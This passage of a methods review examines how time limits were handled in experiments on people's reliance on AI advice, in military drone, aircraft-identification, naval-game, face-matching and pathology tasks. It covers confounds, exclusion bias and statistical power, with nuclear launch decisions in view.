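Tao's summary does not report response times or how many people ran out of time, which would at least suggest how much time pressure the limit created. A second deadline would have tested the limit's effect directly, but 113 people were too few for that. If Tao had split each group between a short and a long deadline, and the launch rates had stayed about the same, the margin of error on the change in the gap would have been about 36 points. Even if extra time had removed the 23-point gap completely, the experiment would probably not have detected the change.

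### Ten or seven seconds to identify an aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 respondents a much smaller decision. They ran the survey in 2022, and a journal published the results in 2024. Respondents used the taper of an aircraft's wing and the shapes of its wing tip and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could keep or change their answer. In some rounds they got no recommendation and their first answer stood. Kahn and colleagues repeated the task with the 236 cadets in May 2025.

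After five practice rounds without a time limit came ten rounds that counted. The first five were always the easier ones and the last five the harder ones, and the harder ones apparently combined the shorter limit, 7 seconds instead of 10, with an aircraft that had a feature entirely hidden. Horowitz and Kahn analyze all this as one variable, the level of difficulty. What they can estimate is therefore a sum:

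*harder rounds − easier rounds = effect of three fewer seconds + effect of a hidden feature + effect of coming later*

Respondents changed their answers about 3.4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. The shorter time limit might have caused all of that increase or none of it. Its effect might even have been larger than 3.4 points, if practice had made respondents more confident by the later rounds and so less willing to change their answers. If the short limit always coincided with the hidden feature, reanalyzing the data cannot distinguish these possibilities.

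The harder rounds raised switching by 3.5 points when the advice came from an AI and by 4.1 points when it came from a human analyst, a difference well within the margin of error. Haste and poor images, in whatever mixture, made people rely more on advisers in general, with no sign of a particular preference for the AI. Some of this reliance was sensible, because a person who can't see the tail has good reason to listen to someone who claims to know what it looks like.

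Horowitz and Kahn could easily have separated the effect of the time limit from that of image difficulty by showing the same people both kinds of image under both limits, in mixed order. With about 80,000 rounds that included advice, the standard error on their difficulty effect was only 0.3 points, and an interaction between the time limit and the image would have had a standard error of about 0.6 points. They did not vary the two separately because they regarded the effects of time constraints and task difficulty as well established by earlier research. Their own hypotheses concerned people's knowledge of AI, their trust in it and their confidence in themselves.

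Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, because a feature was hidden in the harder rounds and participants could not check a recommendation against it. If the easier rounds were the 10-second ones, as the description implies, the main comparison of cadets with civilians used a single time limit, even though the limit nominally varied across the experiment.

Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, compared with 9.0 percent for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Both rates look low partly because the totals seem to include rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong AI advice and adjusted for differences such as age and background in AI, the estimates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. On either measure, cadets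 made the error less than half as often. Because the study used only one time limit, it does not show whether cadets would lose that advantage with three seconds per aircraft, or whether the public would catch up with a minute.

The time limit seems to have applied only to the first answer. Horowitz and Kahn write that respondents had 10 or 7 seconds "to make an identification", and neither paper mentions a limit on the second step, when people decided whether to accept the advice. The ten first answers could have taken 85 seconds at most, while the median cadet spent 12 minutes on the whole survey. As described, the time limit affected how well people saw the aircraft and perhaps how sure they felt, but not how long they could weigh the recommendation.

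A leader facing a missile warning would be short of time mainly after the assessment arrives, when they would need to question it. The aircraft results come from people who were hurried before they received advice. Using those results to predict what the leader would do assumes that time pressure has the same effect before the advice as after it.

The untimed practice rounds add another reason for caution. With a clear view of every aircraft, the 702 civilians identified only 52 percent correctly, barely better than a coin toss, while cadets got 77 percent right. Many of the civilians evidently hadn't learned to use the guide, so a few more seconds would not have helped them much. Their reliance on advice at 10 seconds may reflect poor skill at the task more than a shortage of time. The time limit may have mattered more for the cadets, who could do the task.

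### Brief images and unlimited deliberation

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, separated viewing time from decision time more clearly, although their aim was to test whether people trust a robot more when it looks and acts human. In their simulated drone missions, participants saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, just over five seconds in all. A symbol on each image marked it as an enemy or civilian target. One of the images then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. They could keep this image on the screen for as long as they wanted.

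After the participant's first answer, a robot randomly agreed or disagreed. The participant then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67.3 percent in the second (423 participants). They almost never reversed it when the robot agreed. In the first experiment, 72.1 percent of initial answers were correct, but accuracy after the robot disagreed was 53.8 percent. In the second, it fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and Holbrook and colleagues had reminded participants that mistakes could mean the deaths of children.

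These people gave in to bad advice even though they had no deadline, which suggests that having time to think is not always enough to resist it. But the experiment had no hurried group, so a deadline might have caused more reversals or made no difference.

Extra time to think was also of limited use in this task, because the symbol had disappeared and participants could not see it again. Those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had been about 66 percent confident in it beforehand, compared with about 49 percent for those who reversed. A longer look at the images might have raised confidence and reduced reversals, but a longer pause afterwards would not have. For the same reason, "reliance" describes much of what Holbrook and colleagues found better than "automation bias" does. Participants followed worthless advice, but they got no feedback on their accuracy and had little evidence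 left to show them that the advice was worthless.

Similarly, an analyst in a warning center who sees a radar track for a few seconds and then has ten minutes to discuss it might benefit from the extra time only if they can call up the track again or get new data.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate for a set period before they see the AI's recommendation. Their participants had already committed to an answer before hearing from the robot, yet they still changed most of the answers it challenged. A later experiment could vary the length of a compulsory delay to test whether it works better than a compulsory first answer.

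### Thirty seconds per move in a naval game

*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) uses a task in which the player commands a carrier group with five aircraft and must protect one carrier while attacking another. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, one AI adviser recommends how many aircraft to send on defense and another recommends how many to send on attack. The player has 30 seconds to decide. Waiting can do harm because the battle continues in the meantime, whereas nothing happened in the drone simulation while participants decided.

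The game comes closer to a crisis than a questionnaire with a timer does, because enemy aircraft may be closing on the carrier while the player thinks. A player might therefore hurry even with most of the 30 seconds left. In the nuclear-warning thesis, answering after 20 seconds led to the same outcome as answering after 100.

Thirty video game players took part, and Parakh and Feigh analyzed data from 26 of them. Each played six games that counted. Parakh and Feigh mainly studied how players reacted to losing. After a bad game, players often held back their attack aircraft in the next one, although the timing of the defense affected the score more. Parakh and Feigh attribute these misplaced corrections to the delay before players saw a result, combined with having two advisers to blame. The advisers were not always right, and the best results came from knowing when to overrule them.

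The 30-second limit could have contributed, since a player with little time may settle for a crude explanation of what went wrong. But players could think between games, when no clock was running, so a longer limit on each move might not have helped. Because every player had the same limit, the results don't show whether it contributed.

Parakh and Feigh collected data on time pressure but report no results from it. They recorded how long each player took over every decision, up to 1,092 decisions if all the games ran their full length. At the end, they asked players whether 30 seconds was too short, reasonable or more than enough, and how mentally demanding the decisions were on a scale from 1 to 10. Their analysis uses only the players' moves and scores, so readers cannot tell whether the players felt rushed.

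Those records could be useful even without a second time limit, because a game with many enemy aircraft gives the player more to check in the same 30 seconds. If players took 12 seconds per move in the easy games and 28 in the hard ones, they were probably under time pressure only in the hard ones. As in the aircraft task, however, two things changed together. Players had poorly trained advisers in the easy games and well-trained ones in the others, so a slow decision might reflect a harder battle or advice that merited more attention.

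### Binding and non-binding limits

A time limit is binding if it stops someone who would otherwise have taken longer. For example, the 15-minute countdown in the virtual-reality launch simulation may not bind for a player who decides after four minutes. Whether a limit binds can vary by participant and by scenario.

Response times can indicate whether a time limit put people under pressure. Suppose 100 people decide under a 30-second limit. If 60 of them answer in the last two seconds, many probably wanted longer. If nearly all of them answer within 12 seconds, extending the limit to a minute would probably change little. The number of people who ran out of time also helps, provided the researcher explains what happened to their answers. Horowitz and Kahn do not discuss this, but they don't seem to have lost rounds because people ran out of time. One of their nine equally likely conditions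 offered no advice, so about eight-ninths of the 90,160 rounds, or 80,142, should have included advice. Their analysis has 80,158. Either nearly everyone answered in time, or the survey recorded an answer for those who didn't.

Even a full set of response times can mislead, because people who know about a deadline plan around it. Someone with 105 seconds might decide to read only the AI's summary and a few of the indicators, and finish with 30 seconds left. Their response time would suggest that they had enough time, although the limit had determined what they read. To detect this, researchers need another group with a longer limit or no limit. One military drone task includes such a comparison, with limits of 15 and 4 seconds.

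A fixed time limit still allows the comparisons these experiments were designed to make. In Tao's thesis, everyone had the same 105 seconds, so the deadline alone can't explain why people with a reliable AI launched more often than people whose AI had failed. That finding holds for the pace Tao tested, with the caveat that the numbers were small. It is also relevant to training, because people became more skeptical after a single bad failure without having extra time to think.

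Applying the result to a different pace requires an assumption about how time and advice interact, even if the experiment's time limit matches that of a real crisis. A researcher could give participants six minutes, Blair's upper estimate for a president. That would be leisurely for reviewing 25 short indicators alone, but might be very rushed for a conference call with several commanders, a briefing and a list of strike options. Time pressure depends on how much work has to be done within the limit, so two experiments with the same limit may test quite different amounts of it.

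## Military experiments that vary the time limit

Researchers in Belgium gave military cadets and officers 15 seconds or 4 seconds to decide whether a drone should attack, with or without AI advice. An experiment in a related preprint also included advice that was plainly wrong. These experiments come closer than the aircraft task to testing whether time pressure makes soldiers follow AI advice, but how reliable their results are depends on how the researchers applied the deadline and how many people took part.

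### How to run a deadline

Researchers often choose a time limit by first letting some people do the task without one and recording how long they take. Suppose half of them answer in 8 to 14 seconds, a quarter are faster and a quarter are slower. A 30-second limit would then hurry almost nobody. A 7-second limit would hurry more than three-quarters of people but leave the task possible, while a 2-second limit would mostly test how fast they can press a button.

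An untimed group is also useful in the main experiment. Many studies compare people told to hurry with people told to wait and think, but telling people to wait may change their behavior as much as telling them to hurry. *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions*, a study of economic games, used a third group, given no instruction about time, as a benchmark.

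The researcher must also decide when the clock starts. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* criticizes earlier experiments for putting a 10-second limit on the decision screen alone, because participants could spend as long as they liked on the instructions and make up their minds before the countdown began. Its solution was to put the instructions and the decision on one screen, under one limit. This prevents participants from deciding before the clock starts, but it leaves slow readers less time to think.

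Experiments can limit the time people have before AI advice arrives or the time they have after it, and these limits may have different effects. According to *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), which covers AI in emergency medicine, people rely on AI more when they have had little time to look at a case before the advice, and follow it less blindly when they have enough time afterwards. The aircraft task apparently limited only the time before the advice.

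A visible countdown lets people pace themselves, but it also takes up some of their attention and may make them feel rushed even when they have plenty of time. People who can't see a clock have to guess how much time is left, and some will run out without having hurried.

Many researchers measure felt time pressure with the "temporal demand" question from the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) gives a reason to ask it even when everyone has the same time limit. In one group, people solving puzzles could press a button to have an AI make a move. In another, the AI moved after a delay they had set. These groups rated temporal demand at 5.4 and 5.5 on average, against 4.5 in a control group. The evidence is weak, since the overall difference was barely significant (p = 0.048) and neither group differed significantly from the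 control group on its own. If the pattern is real, having an AI available can make people feel more hurried, and a researcher who compared only long and short deadlines would miss this effect.

When participants answer late, a researcher can keep their answers, discard them, repeat the trial, skip to the next one, or count silence as a decision to do nothing. This choice can make an effect appear where none exists, as psychologists who study cooperation found.

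### How dropping late answers misled researchers

In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people are more generous when they have to decide quickly. In their experiment, each of four players received some money and chose how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally among the players. A player got back only one cent for every two they contributed, so a selfish player would give nothing, but the group earned most if everyone gave everything. Players who had to decide within 10 seconds gave more than players who had to wait at least 10 seconds. Rand and his colleagues concluded that people's first impulse is to cooperate.

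The comparison left out everyone who had broken the time rule, including about half of the hurried players. In *Intuition and cooperation reconsidered*, Tinghög, Andersson and Bonn (2013) reported five experiments with about 2,500 people in three countries. None of the experiments confirmed the finding, which the researchers called an artefact of those exclusions.

In studies that only record response times, slow deciders tend to give less. Dropping late answers therefore biases the comparison by removing slow, less generous players from the hurried group, while similar players stay in the waiting group because they follow its rule without trying. The two groups then differ in their members as well as their time limits, which random assignment is supposed to prevent.

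In *Registered Replication Report*, Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people. On Rand's advice, they added a visible countdown, but 65.9 percent of the players told to hurry still missed the time limit. Across all players, those told to hurry gave 0.37 percentage points less than those told to wait, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.60 points less to 1.86 points more. Among players who followed the timing rules, those told to hurry gave 10.37 points more.

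At one laboratory, in Grenoble, excluding players who broke the timing rules widened the gap in giving between hurried and waiting players from nearly zero to 23 percentage points. The 107 hurried players gave an average of 64.3 percent of their money, and the 114 waiting players gave 64.6 percent. Only 25 of the hurried players answered in time. They gave an average of 86.5 percent, so the other 82 must have averaged about 57.5 percent. The waiting players who followed the rule gave an average of 63.6 percent.

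The safer method, called an intent-to-treat analysis, keeps everyone in the group they were assigned to. But if most people ignore the time limit, it estimates the effect of telling people to hurry, which may be much smaller than the effect of hurrying. Rand made a version of this argument in his reply, which Medical Xpress (2017) reported. He accepted that either a real effect or selection bias could explain the replication's results, and offered further analyses to support a real effect.

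It is better to get people to answer on time than to have to decide whether to exclude those who don't. In *Is intuition really cooperative?*, Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018) let participants practice with the on-screen slider first and paid no bonus for late answers. Ninety percent of the hurried players met the limit. With instructions like the original ones, the hurried players gave 7.44 points more when everyone was included and 7.12 points more when players who broke the time rule were excluded, so the exclusion hardly mattered. The experiment did not settle whether haste promotes generosity, because there was no difference with longer instructions. In *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions*, where 93.6 percent of hurried players were on time, the limit also had no detectable effect.

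Researchers could easily make the same mistake when studying AI advice. Suppose 100 people receive a wrong recommendation. Under a long deadline, 40 accept it at once, and the other 60 check the evidence and overrule it. Under a short deadline, 40 still accept it at once, but 30 of the other 60 run out of time while checking. If the researchers drop those 30, 40 of the remaining 70 people, or 57 percent, followed the bad advice, compared with 40 percent under the long deadline. Time pressure would seem to have made people more reliant on the AI, even though the same number accepted its advice under both deadlines.

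### Fifteen seconds or four to decide on an attack

*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that recruited 36 cadets and officers from the Royal Military Academy in Brussels, with an average age of 26. Participants played drone operators who had to attack a group of enemies or hold fire. The task resembles one that the group introduced in a preprint, *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prevel and Caspar, 2024), to study how autonomous systems affect moral decisions.

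The trials used three kinds of scenario. In "Attack" trials there were enemies and no risk to civilians or infrastructure. In "No-Attack" trials there were no enemies, or the likely harm outweighed the military gain. "Moral" trials had no easy answer, because an attack could kill civilians or destroy infrastructure and holding fire could lead to the deaths of allied troops.

Every participant worked under both time limits, with and without AI. Each completed 180 decisions in 12 blocks of 15 trials, with one block for every combination of scenario type, time limit and AI condition. Any AI advice appeared after the participant had reviewed the scenario and before the final decision. A picture then showed the outcome, and the participant rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 to 100. If a participant missed the deadline, the next trial began.

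Salatino and colleagues expected people to rely on the AI more when they had only four seconds. In some earlier civilian experiments, people had caught fewer of a machine's errors under shorter time limits. But the researchers report that attack rates varied with scenario type, with no effect of the AI or the time limit and no interaction between the two. Participants attacked in 95.8 percent of Attack trials, 1.8 percent of No-Attack trials and 60.3 percent of Moral trials.

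This is weak evidence that haste leaves reliance unchanged, because the attack rate is a poor measure of reliance. If the AI recommended an attack in half of the Moral trials and restraint in the other half, people who followed it more closely would attack more often in the first half and less often in the second, and the average could stay the same. The analysis does not separate trials by what the AI recommended. The clear-cut trials are also of little help, because attack rates of 96 and 2 percent left little room for haste to change anything.

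Time pressure might also have had opposing effects in the Moral trials. *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making* describes a theory that hurried people fall back on rules such as not harming others, because weighing costs and benefits takes effort. Hurried participants would then attack less often when civilians are at risk. If they also deferred more to an AI that favored attacking, the two effects could cancel out.

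The results for responsibility were clearer. Participants rated how responsible they felt at an average of 75.22 without AI and 69.11 with it. The average was 73.26 with a 15-second limit and 70.82 with a 4-second limit. Both differences were statistically significant but small, at about 3 percent and 1 percent of the 200-point scale. The shorter limit reduced ratings most in Moral trials, from 73.82 to 70.28.

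The effect of the time limit doesn't show that pressure leads to overreliance, though Salatino and colleagues take it as support for the idea that pressure may do so. The figures for 15 and 4 seconds average over trials with and without AI, so they include many decisions made with no machine to rely on. People with four seconds to decide might reasonably feel less responsible for the result simply because they had so little time to think.

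#### How many people the analysis included

The attack analysis seems to leave out some of the 36 participants. Salatino and colleagues report the effect of scenario type as F(1.02, 27.68), where the numbers in brackets are degrees of freedom. When every participant goes through every condition, dividing the second number by the first gives the number of participants minus one. (A standard statistical correction makes the numbers fractional here, but shrinks both in the same proportion.) Here the division gives 27.1, so the analysis covered about 28 people. The reported effect size of 0.89 is consistent with this, since it would have been 0.87 with 36 people. The responsibility analysis has 1 and 33 degrees of freedom, which means it covered 34 people.

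Salatino and colleagues do not explain why eight people are missing from one analysis and two from the other. Missed deadlines alone can't explain the difference, because a skipped trial lost both the decision and the rating and would have reduced both analyses equally.

Skipped trials could still have distorted the attack rates. People probably missed the deadline most often when they found the decision hard, which would remove the hardest decisions from the four-second blocks. For example, a person might attack in 9 of 15 Moral trials (60 percent) with 15 seconds to decide. With four seconds, the same person might miss three trials and attack in 7 of the other 12 (58 percent), so the rate would seem almost unchanged. But the rate over all 15 trials would be 47 percent if the person would have held fire in all three missed trials, and 67 percent if they would have attacked in all three.

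In a real operation, running out of time means that the operator has not attacked or the president has not launched. Counting missed trials as trials without an attack gives an attack rate of 47 percent, so the same data would suggest that haste reduces attacks. AI advice complicates the analysis further if it helps people answer in time, because the data from the blocks with AI then include more of the hard cases. Salatino and colleagues don't report how many trials people missed, how quickly they responded, or how they rated the time pressure they felt, so four seconds may also have been enough for people who had grown used to the task.

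### Advice that was plainly wrong

The preprint *Split-Second Decisions* addresses the weakness of the attack rate as a measure. Military cadets and officers again decided whether a drone should bomb a position, with or without AI and under high or low time pressure, but some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong, so the experiment tests automation bias.

Participants made the wrong choice more often when the AI recommended it, and this effect did not grow under time pressure. Time pressure on its own did not significantly change moral decisions or increase reliance on the AI. Participants felt less responsible when they worked with the AI, especially under high pressure, but seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when the AI was wrong. The abstract concludes that moral decision-making may be "more robust to cognitive constraints than previously thought". It gives no sample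 size, error rates or statistics for the interaction.

According to its supplement, *Split-Second Decisions* drew its scenarios from 128 situations that differed in the importance of the target, the risk to civilians and infrastructure, and the danger to allied troops. Five officers rated the situations, judging 15 to be clear cases for attacking, 15 to be clear cases for holding fire, and 55 to be morally demanding. A second group of five officers then said whether they would attack in those 55. The final Moral trials are 15 situations in which at least one officer in the second group chose to attack.

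Those officers attacked 20 percent of the time, while the participants in the 2025 article attacked in 60 percent of Moral trials. If the scenarios were the same, as the matching numbers suggest, experienced officers and trainees judged them very differently, and there was no agreed answer for deciding whether the AI was right. Tests of automation bias therefore have to use the clear-cut trials.

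The matching numbers raise two other possibilities. If all four blocks of 15 used the same 15 Moral scenarios, each person saw every scenario four times. Someone who had already considered a scenario for 15 seconds could then repeat the same answer within four seconds, so the shorter limit would have little effect. The article and the preprint may also describe some of the same participants, in which case they are not two independent tests.

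Both fit the rule used earlier for counting experiments on AI-aided crisis decisions, and adding them brings the total to 13. Of these, four varied the time limit, three set no limit on the decision, two used a fixed limit and four are unclear. If the two additions are one experiment, the total is 12, and three varied the limit. Either way, the claim that most such experiments don't vary the time limit now holds only if at least two of the four unclear ones didn't vary it.

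The preprint does support the conclusion that a lack of time can't fully explain automation bias, since some soldiers followed obviously wrong advice even under the longer limit. Holbrook and colleagues similarly found that their robot changed people's minds even without a deadline.

The null result on time pressure is less informative than it looks, because the errors were obvious. Someone can see in four seconds that an AI has recommended bombing a place with no enemies in it, but it takes far longer to notice that two sensors which seem to confirm each other depend on the same faulty feed. A short deadline might cause people to miss many more subtle errors like this, even if it makes no difference to obvious ones.

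### The interaction as a difference of differences

The preprint's central question concerns an interaction. To illustrate one, the table below gives invented rates of wrong decisions under the long limit and two possible results under the short one.

| Wrong decisions (all invented) | No AI | Wrong AI advice | Effect of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 5% | 15% | +10 points |
| 4 seconds, if haste only adds mistakes | 15% | 25% | +10 points |
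| 4 seconds, if haste also adds reliance | 15% | 35% | +20 points |

The interaction is the effect of the advice at 4 seconds minus its effect at 15 seconds. If haste makes people worse at the task but no more inclined to follow the machine, the interaction is (25 − 15) − (15 − 5) = 0 points. If haste also makes them rely more on the machine, the interaction is (35 − 15) − (15 − 5) = 10 points.

Even when the interaction is zero, the error rate among people with AI rises from 15 to 25 percent. A researcher who tested only these people could easily, but wrongly, blame the AI for all ten percentage points. The groups without AI show that people would have made those extra mistakes anyway.

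### Why an interaction takes so many people

When each person takes part in only one condition, detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. Schwartz and Horowitz would therefore have needed 3,200 respondents instead of 800. If N people are split evenly among the four groups and the standard deviation is σ, the standard error is 2σ/√N for the average effect of AI and 4σ/√N for the interaction.

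Suppose about 20 percent of decisions are wrong, which makes the standard deviation, σ, about 0.4. A study is usually considered large enough if it has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect, which requires the effect to be about 2.8 times its standard error. The study would then need about 500 people to detect a 10-percentage-point effect of AI and about 2,000 to detect an interaction of the same size.

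Interactions are also often smaller than the effects they modify. For the interaction to match a 10-point average effect of AI, the advice would have to add 5 points of error under the long deadline and 15 under the short one, three times as much. If the advice added 7.5 and 12.5 points instead, the interaction would be 5 points and the study would need about 8,000 people.

Salatino and colleagues avoided numbers like these by testing everyone repeatedly in every condition, but the precision is still limited. If each Moral decision independently has a 60 percent chance of being "attack", chance alone moves a person's attack rate in a block of 15 decisions by about 13 points in either direction. The interaction combines four such blocks, and with 28 people its 95 percent confidence interval extends about 10 points each way. The true interval could be somewhat narrower, because people answer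 some scenarios the same way every time, or wider, if the deadline affects some people more than others.

The estimate is even less precise for plainly wrong advice, which has to be rare because participants would soon stop following an AI that was wrong most of the time. With 36 participants and invented figures of three plainly wrong recommendations per block and mistakes in 20 percent of the relevant decisions, the interval would extend about 16 percentage points each way. The experiment could easily fail to detect that a deadline had doubled the effect of bad advice from 10 points to 20.

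A null result is much more convincing with a large sample. *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* tested whether the effect of a time limit differed between two versions of a cooperation game. The analysis included 1,384 people and found no significant interaction (p = 0.825). The reported statistics imply an estimate less than one percentage point from zero, with a confidence interval extending about 6 points each way. This rules out a 15-point interaction in that experiment, but not a 4-point one.

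Researchers can also state in advance the smallest effect their design could reliably detect. In *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024) had 206 people make 20 choices each in a game where players could pay to punish a partner who had cheated them. They calculated a 95 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.06, on a scale where statisticians call 0.1 small, and found that time pressure reduced punishment. With a similar figure for the drone experiments, readers could tell whether "no increase under time pressure" means that there is no effect large enough to matter or that there were too few people to detect one. Both are possible on the published evidence, but too little data seems the more likely explanation.

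### From seconds to minutes

Both limits in the drone task are also far shorter than a leader's, a problem that a larger sample would not solve. The early-warning team in Colorado has three minutes, which is 12 times the longer limit, and Blair's figure of six minutes for a president is 24 times that limit.

A shorter time limit also prevents different activities, depending on whether people have seconds or minutes. At 240 words a minute, a person can read 60 words in 15 seconds but only 16 in 4, so cutting the time from 15 seconds to 4 may mean that people don't finish reading the scenario. Cutting it from 12 minutes to 3 would leave a president plenty of time to read a short assessment, but not to ask where the data came from, hear an adviser disagree or wait for data from another sensor. People might follow a machine's advice in the first case because they haven't read the evidence against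 it, and in the second because nobody has had time to find any.

Two limits can't show how the effect of time changes beyond them. Suppose people follow bad advice 40 percent of the time with 4 seconds and 30 percent with 15. At least three patterns fit those two (invented) points:

| If bad advice loses its hold … | People who follow it at six minutes |
|---|---|
| by the same amount with every extra second | 0% |
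| by the same amount each time the limit grows 3.75-fold | about 6% |
| only up to 15 seconds, and then no further | 30% |

The first pattern would suggest that a president with six minutes is not at risk of automation bias, and the last would suggest that the extra minutes would not help. A null result between limits of 4 and 15 seconds is also hard to extend to a six-minute decision, because it might mean either that time never matters or that both limits are too short for the kind of checking that would make a difference.

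Experiments on the scale of seconds apply most directly to people who decide in seconds, such as the crew of an air-defense battery. They may also be relevant to one moment in a launch decision. In Blair's account, a president may have to pick an option after a briefing of only 30 seconds, not much longer than the drone task allowed. The resemblance is limited, though, because the cadets made 180 decisions in a row and saw a result after each one, whereas no president has ever made a launch decision.

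A researcher could connect the two scales by setting limits of, for example, 15 seconds, one minute, four minutes and 16 minutes, and letting participants request more information while the clock runs. If the effect of the AI levelled off after one minute, the researcher would have some basis for predicting the effect at six minutes. But such an experiment would be slow. The time limits for all 180 decisions in the drone task add up to less than half an hour, while 180 decisions at six minutes each would take 18 hours. If each officer had time for only one decision per combination of AI and deadline, instead of 15, the researcher would need 15 times as many officers to match the precision of the drone task, or 420 instead of 28.

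## Time limits and automated advice in civilian tasks

Experiments on civilian tasks, such as matching faces or screening luggage, provide more evidence on how deadlines affect the use of machine advice, though they are not counted among the AI-aided crisis experiments. Most of their questions have a known right answer, so researchers can tell when people should have followed the advice and when they should have rejected it. Short time limits increased reliance on the machine in several of these experiments. There is much less evidence that short limits made people accept more of the machine's mistakes. In one experiment, people who had to hurry after receiving advice followed it less.

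### Useful and harmful reliance

Suppose a person and a machine disagree about a yes-or-no question. One of them must be right, so giving way more often improves the person's score whenever the machine wins more than half of the disagreements. If the machine is right 92 percent of the time and the person 65 percent, and their errors are unrelated, the machine's share of the disagreements is

*(0.92 × 0.35) ÷ (0.92 × 0.35 + 0.08 × 0.65) ≈ 0.86*

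A deadline that made this person defer more would help about six times as often as it hurt. Rice and Keller reported such a benefit in 2009, according to the follow-up article *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*. People with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed its advice and did at least as well as the aid.

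Following a machine's advice does harm when the machine is unreliable, so the overall rate at which people follow advice can't by itself show whether a deadline made their decisions worse. Researchers also need to know what people did when the advice was wrong, but they have few such cases to study because a realistic aid is seldom wrong.

### Faces shown for two, five or ten seconds

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 American adults whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each pair stayed on the screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave a first answer, saw the answer of a simulated face-recognition system and then gave a final answer. They had unlimited time for both answers but could not see the photographs again. The system made two mistakes in each block of 26 pairs, and the instructions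 gave its true accuracy of 92.3 percent.

| Photographs shown for | First answer right | Final answer right | Changed their answer | Right answers lost when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% | 44.4% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% | 45.3% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% | 31.1% |

(The figures for first answers follow from averages that Hua and colleagues report. The last column gives the fall in accuracy as a share of its starting value.)

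The system helped most when people had seen the photographs for only 2 seconds. When participants changed their answers, they almost always adopted the system's verdict, which was right 1,513 times and wrong 138 times. Their final accuracy was still well below the system's 92.3 percent at every time limit, because they often overruled it when it was right. In this task, people therefore lost more accuracy by relying on the system too little than by relying on it too much.

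Part of the extra reliance at 2 seconds came from poorer first answers. People who are wrong more often disagree more often with an accurate system, so they have more chances to switch. If participants had switched in the same share of disagreements at 2 seconds as at 10, changes would have risen from 14.8 percent to 16 or 17 percent. They rose to 17.7 percent, so more frequent disagreement probably accounts for at least half of the increase.

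Hua and colleagues had predicted that people would also accept more of the system's errors under pressure, and the last column of the table seems to support this. But their test found no significant effect (p = 0.29). It compared how many percentage points people lost, which can stay nearly constant while the share of right answers lost goes up. Suppose 50 percent of first answers on these pairs were right at 10 seconds and 40 percent at 2 seconds (both figures invented). Losing 31.1 percent of the right answers at 10 seconds would be a drop of about 16 points, and losing 44.4 percent at 2 seconds would be a drop of about 18. The share is more relevant to a leader who has read a warning correctly and might be talked out of it, but there are few data on it, with about 46 switches to a wrong verdict at each time limit.

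Before this experiment, Hua and colleagues ran one with an easier set of faces. They preregistered it, which means they published their predictions and methods before collecting the data. The results leaned in the predicted direction but were not statistically significant, despite a large sample. The researchers attribute this to a ceiling effect, in which people did so well unaided that the system could improve their performance only slightly. They then chose harder faces for the second experiment, which they also preregistered. Their explanation is plausible, but it also means that the effect may appear only in tasks that people find hard.

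### Tissue samples and computer programs

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 people, nearly all of them pathologists, on a task from their own professional work, estimating what percentage of the cells in an image were tumor cells. The participants judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same images with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown and half had no time limit.

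The researchers measured how far each person's estimate had moved toward the AI's:

*weight on AI = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − first|)*

Someone who moved from 20 percent to 40 percent when the AI's estimate was 60 percent would have given that estimate a weight of 20 ÷ (20 + 20) = 0.5. The average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017).

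Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that this measure ignores direction. Someone who moved from 40 to 30 when the AI's estimate was 60 would score 0.25 despite moving away from the advice. Hurried estimates probably vary more from one occasion to the next, and the formula would count some of that variation as reliance. A regression that accounted for direction gave a similar result, with the AI's weight rising from 0.41 to 0.48. Random variation in people's first estimates could inflate that figure too, because it makes those estimates a poorer guide to the final ones. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how much the estimates vary on their own.

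The countdown did not make harmful reversals more common. Rosbach and colleagues counted cases in which a person first put an image on the correct side of a 25 percent threshold, which matters for DNA sequencing, and then moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 judgments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, about 7 percent each. In these cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the bias more severe. But with only 19 cases on each side, the margin of error on the 8.4-point difference is about 12 points, so the difference could easily be chance.

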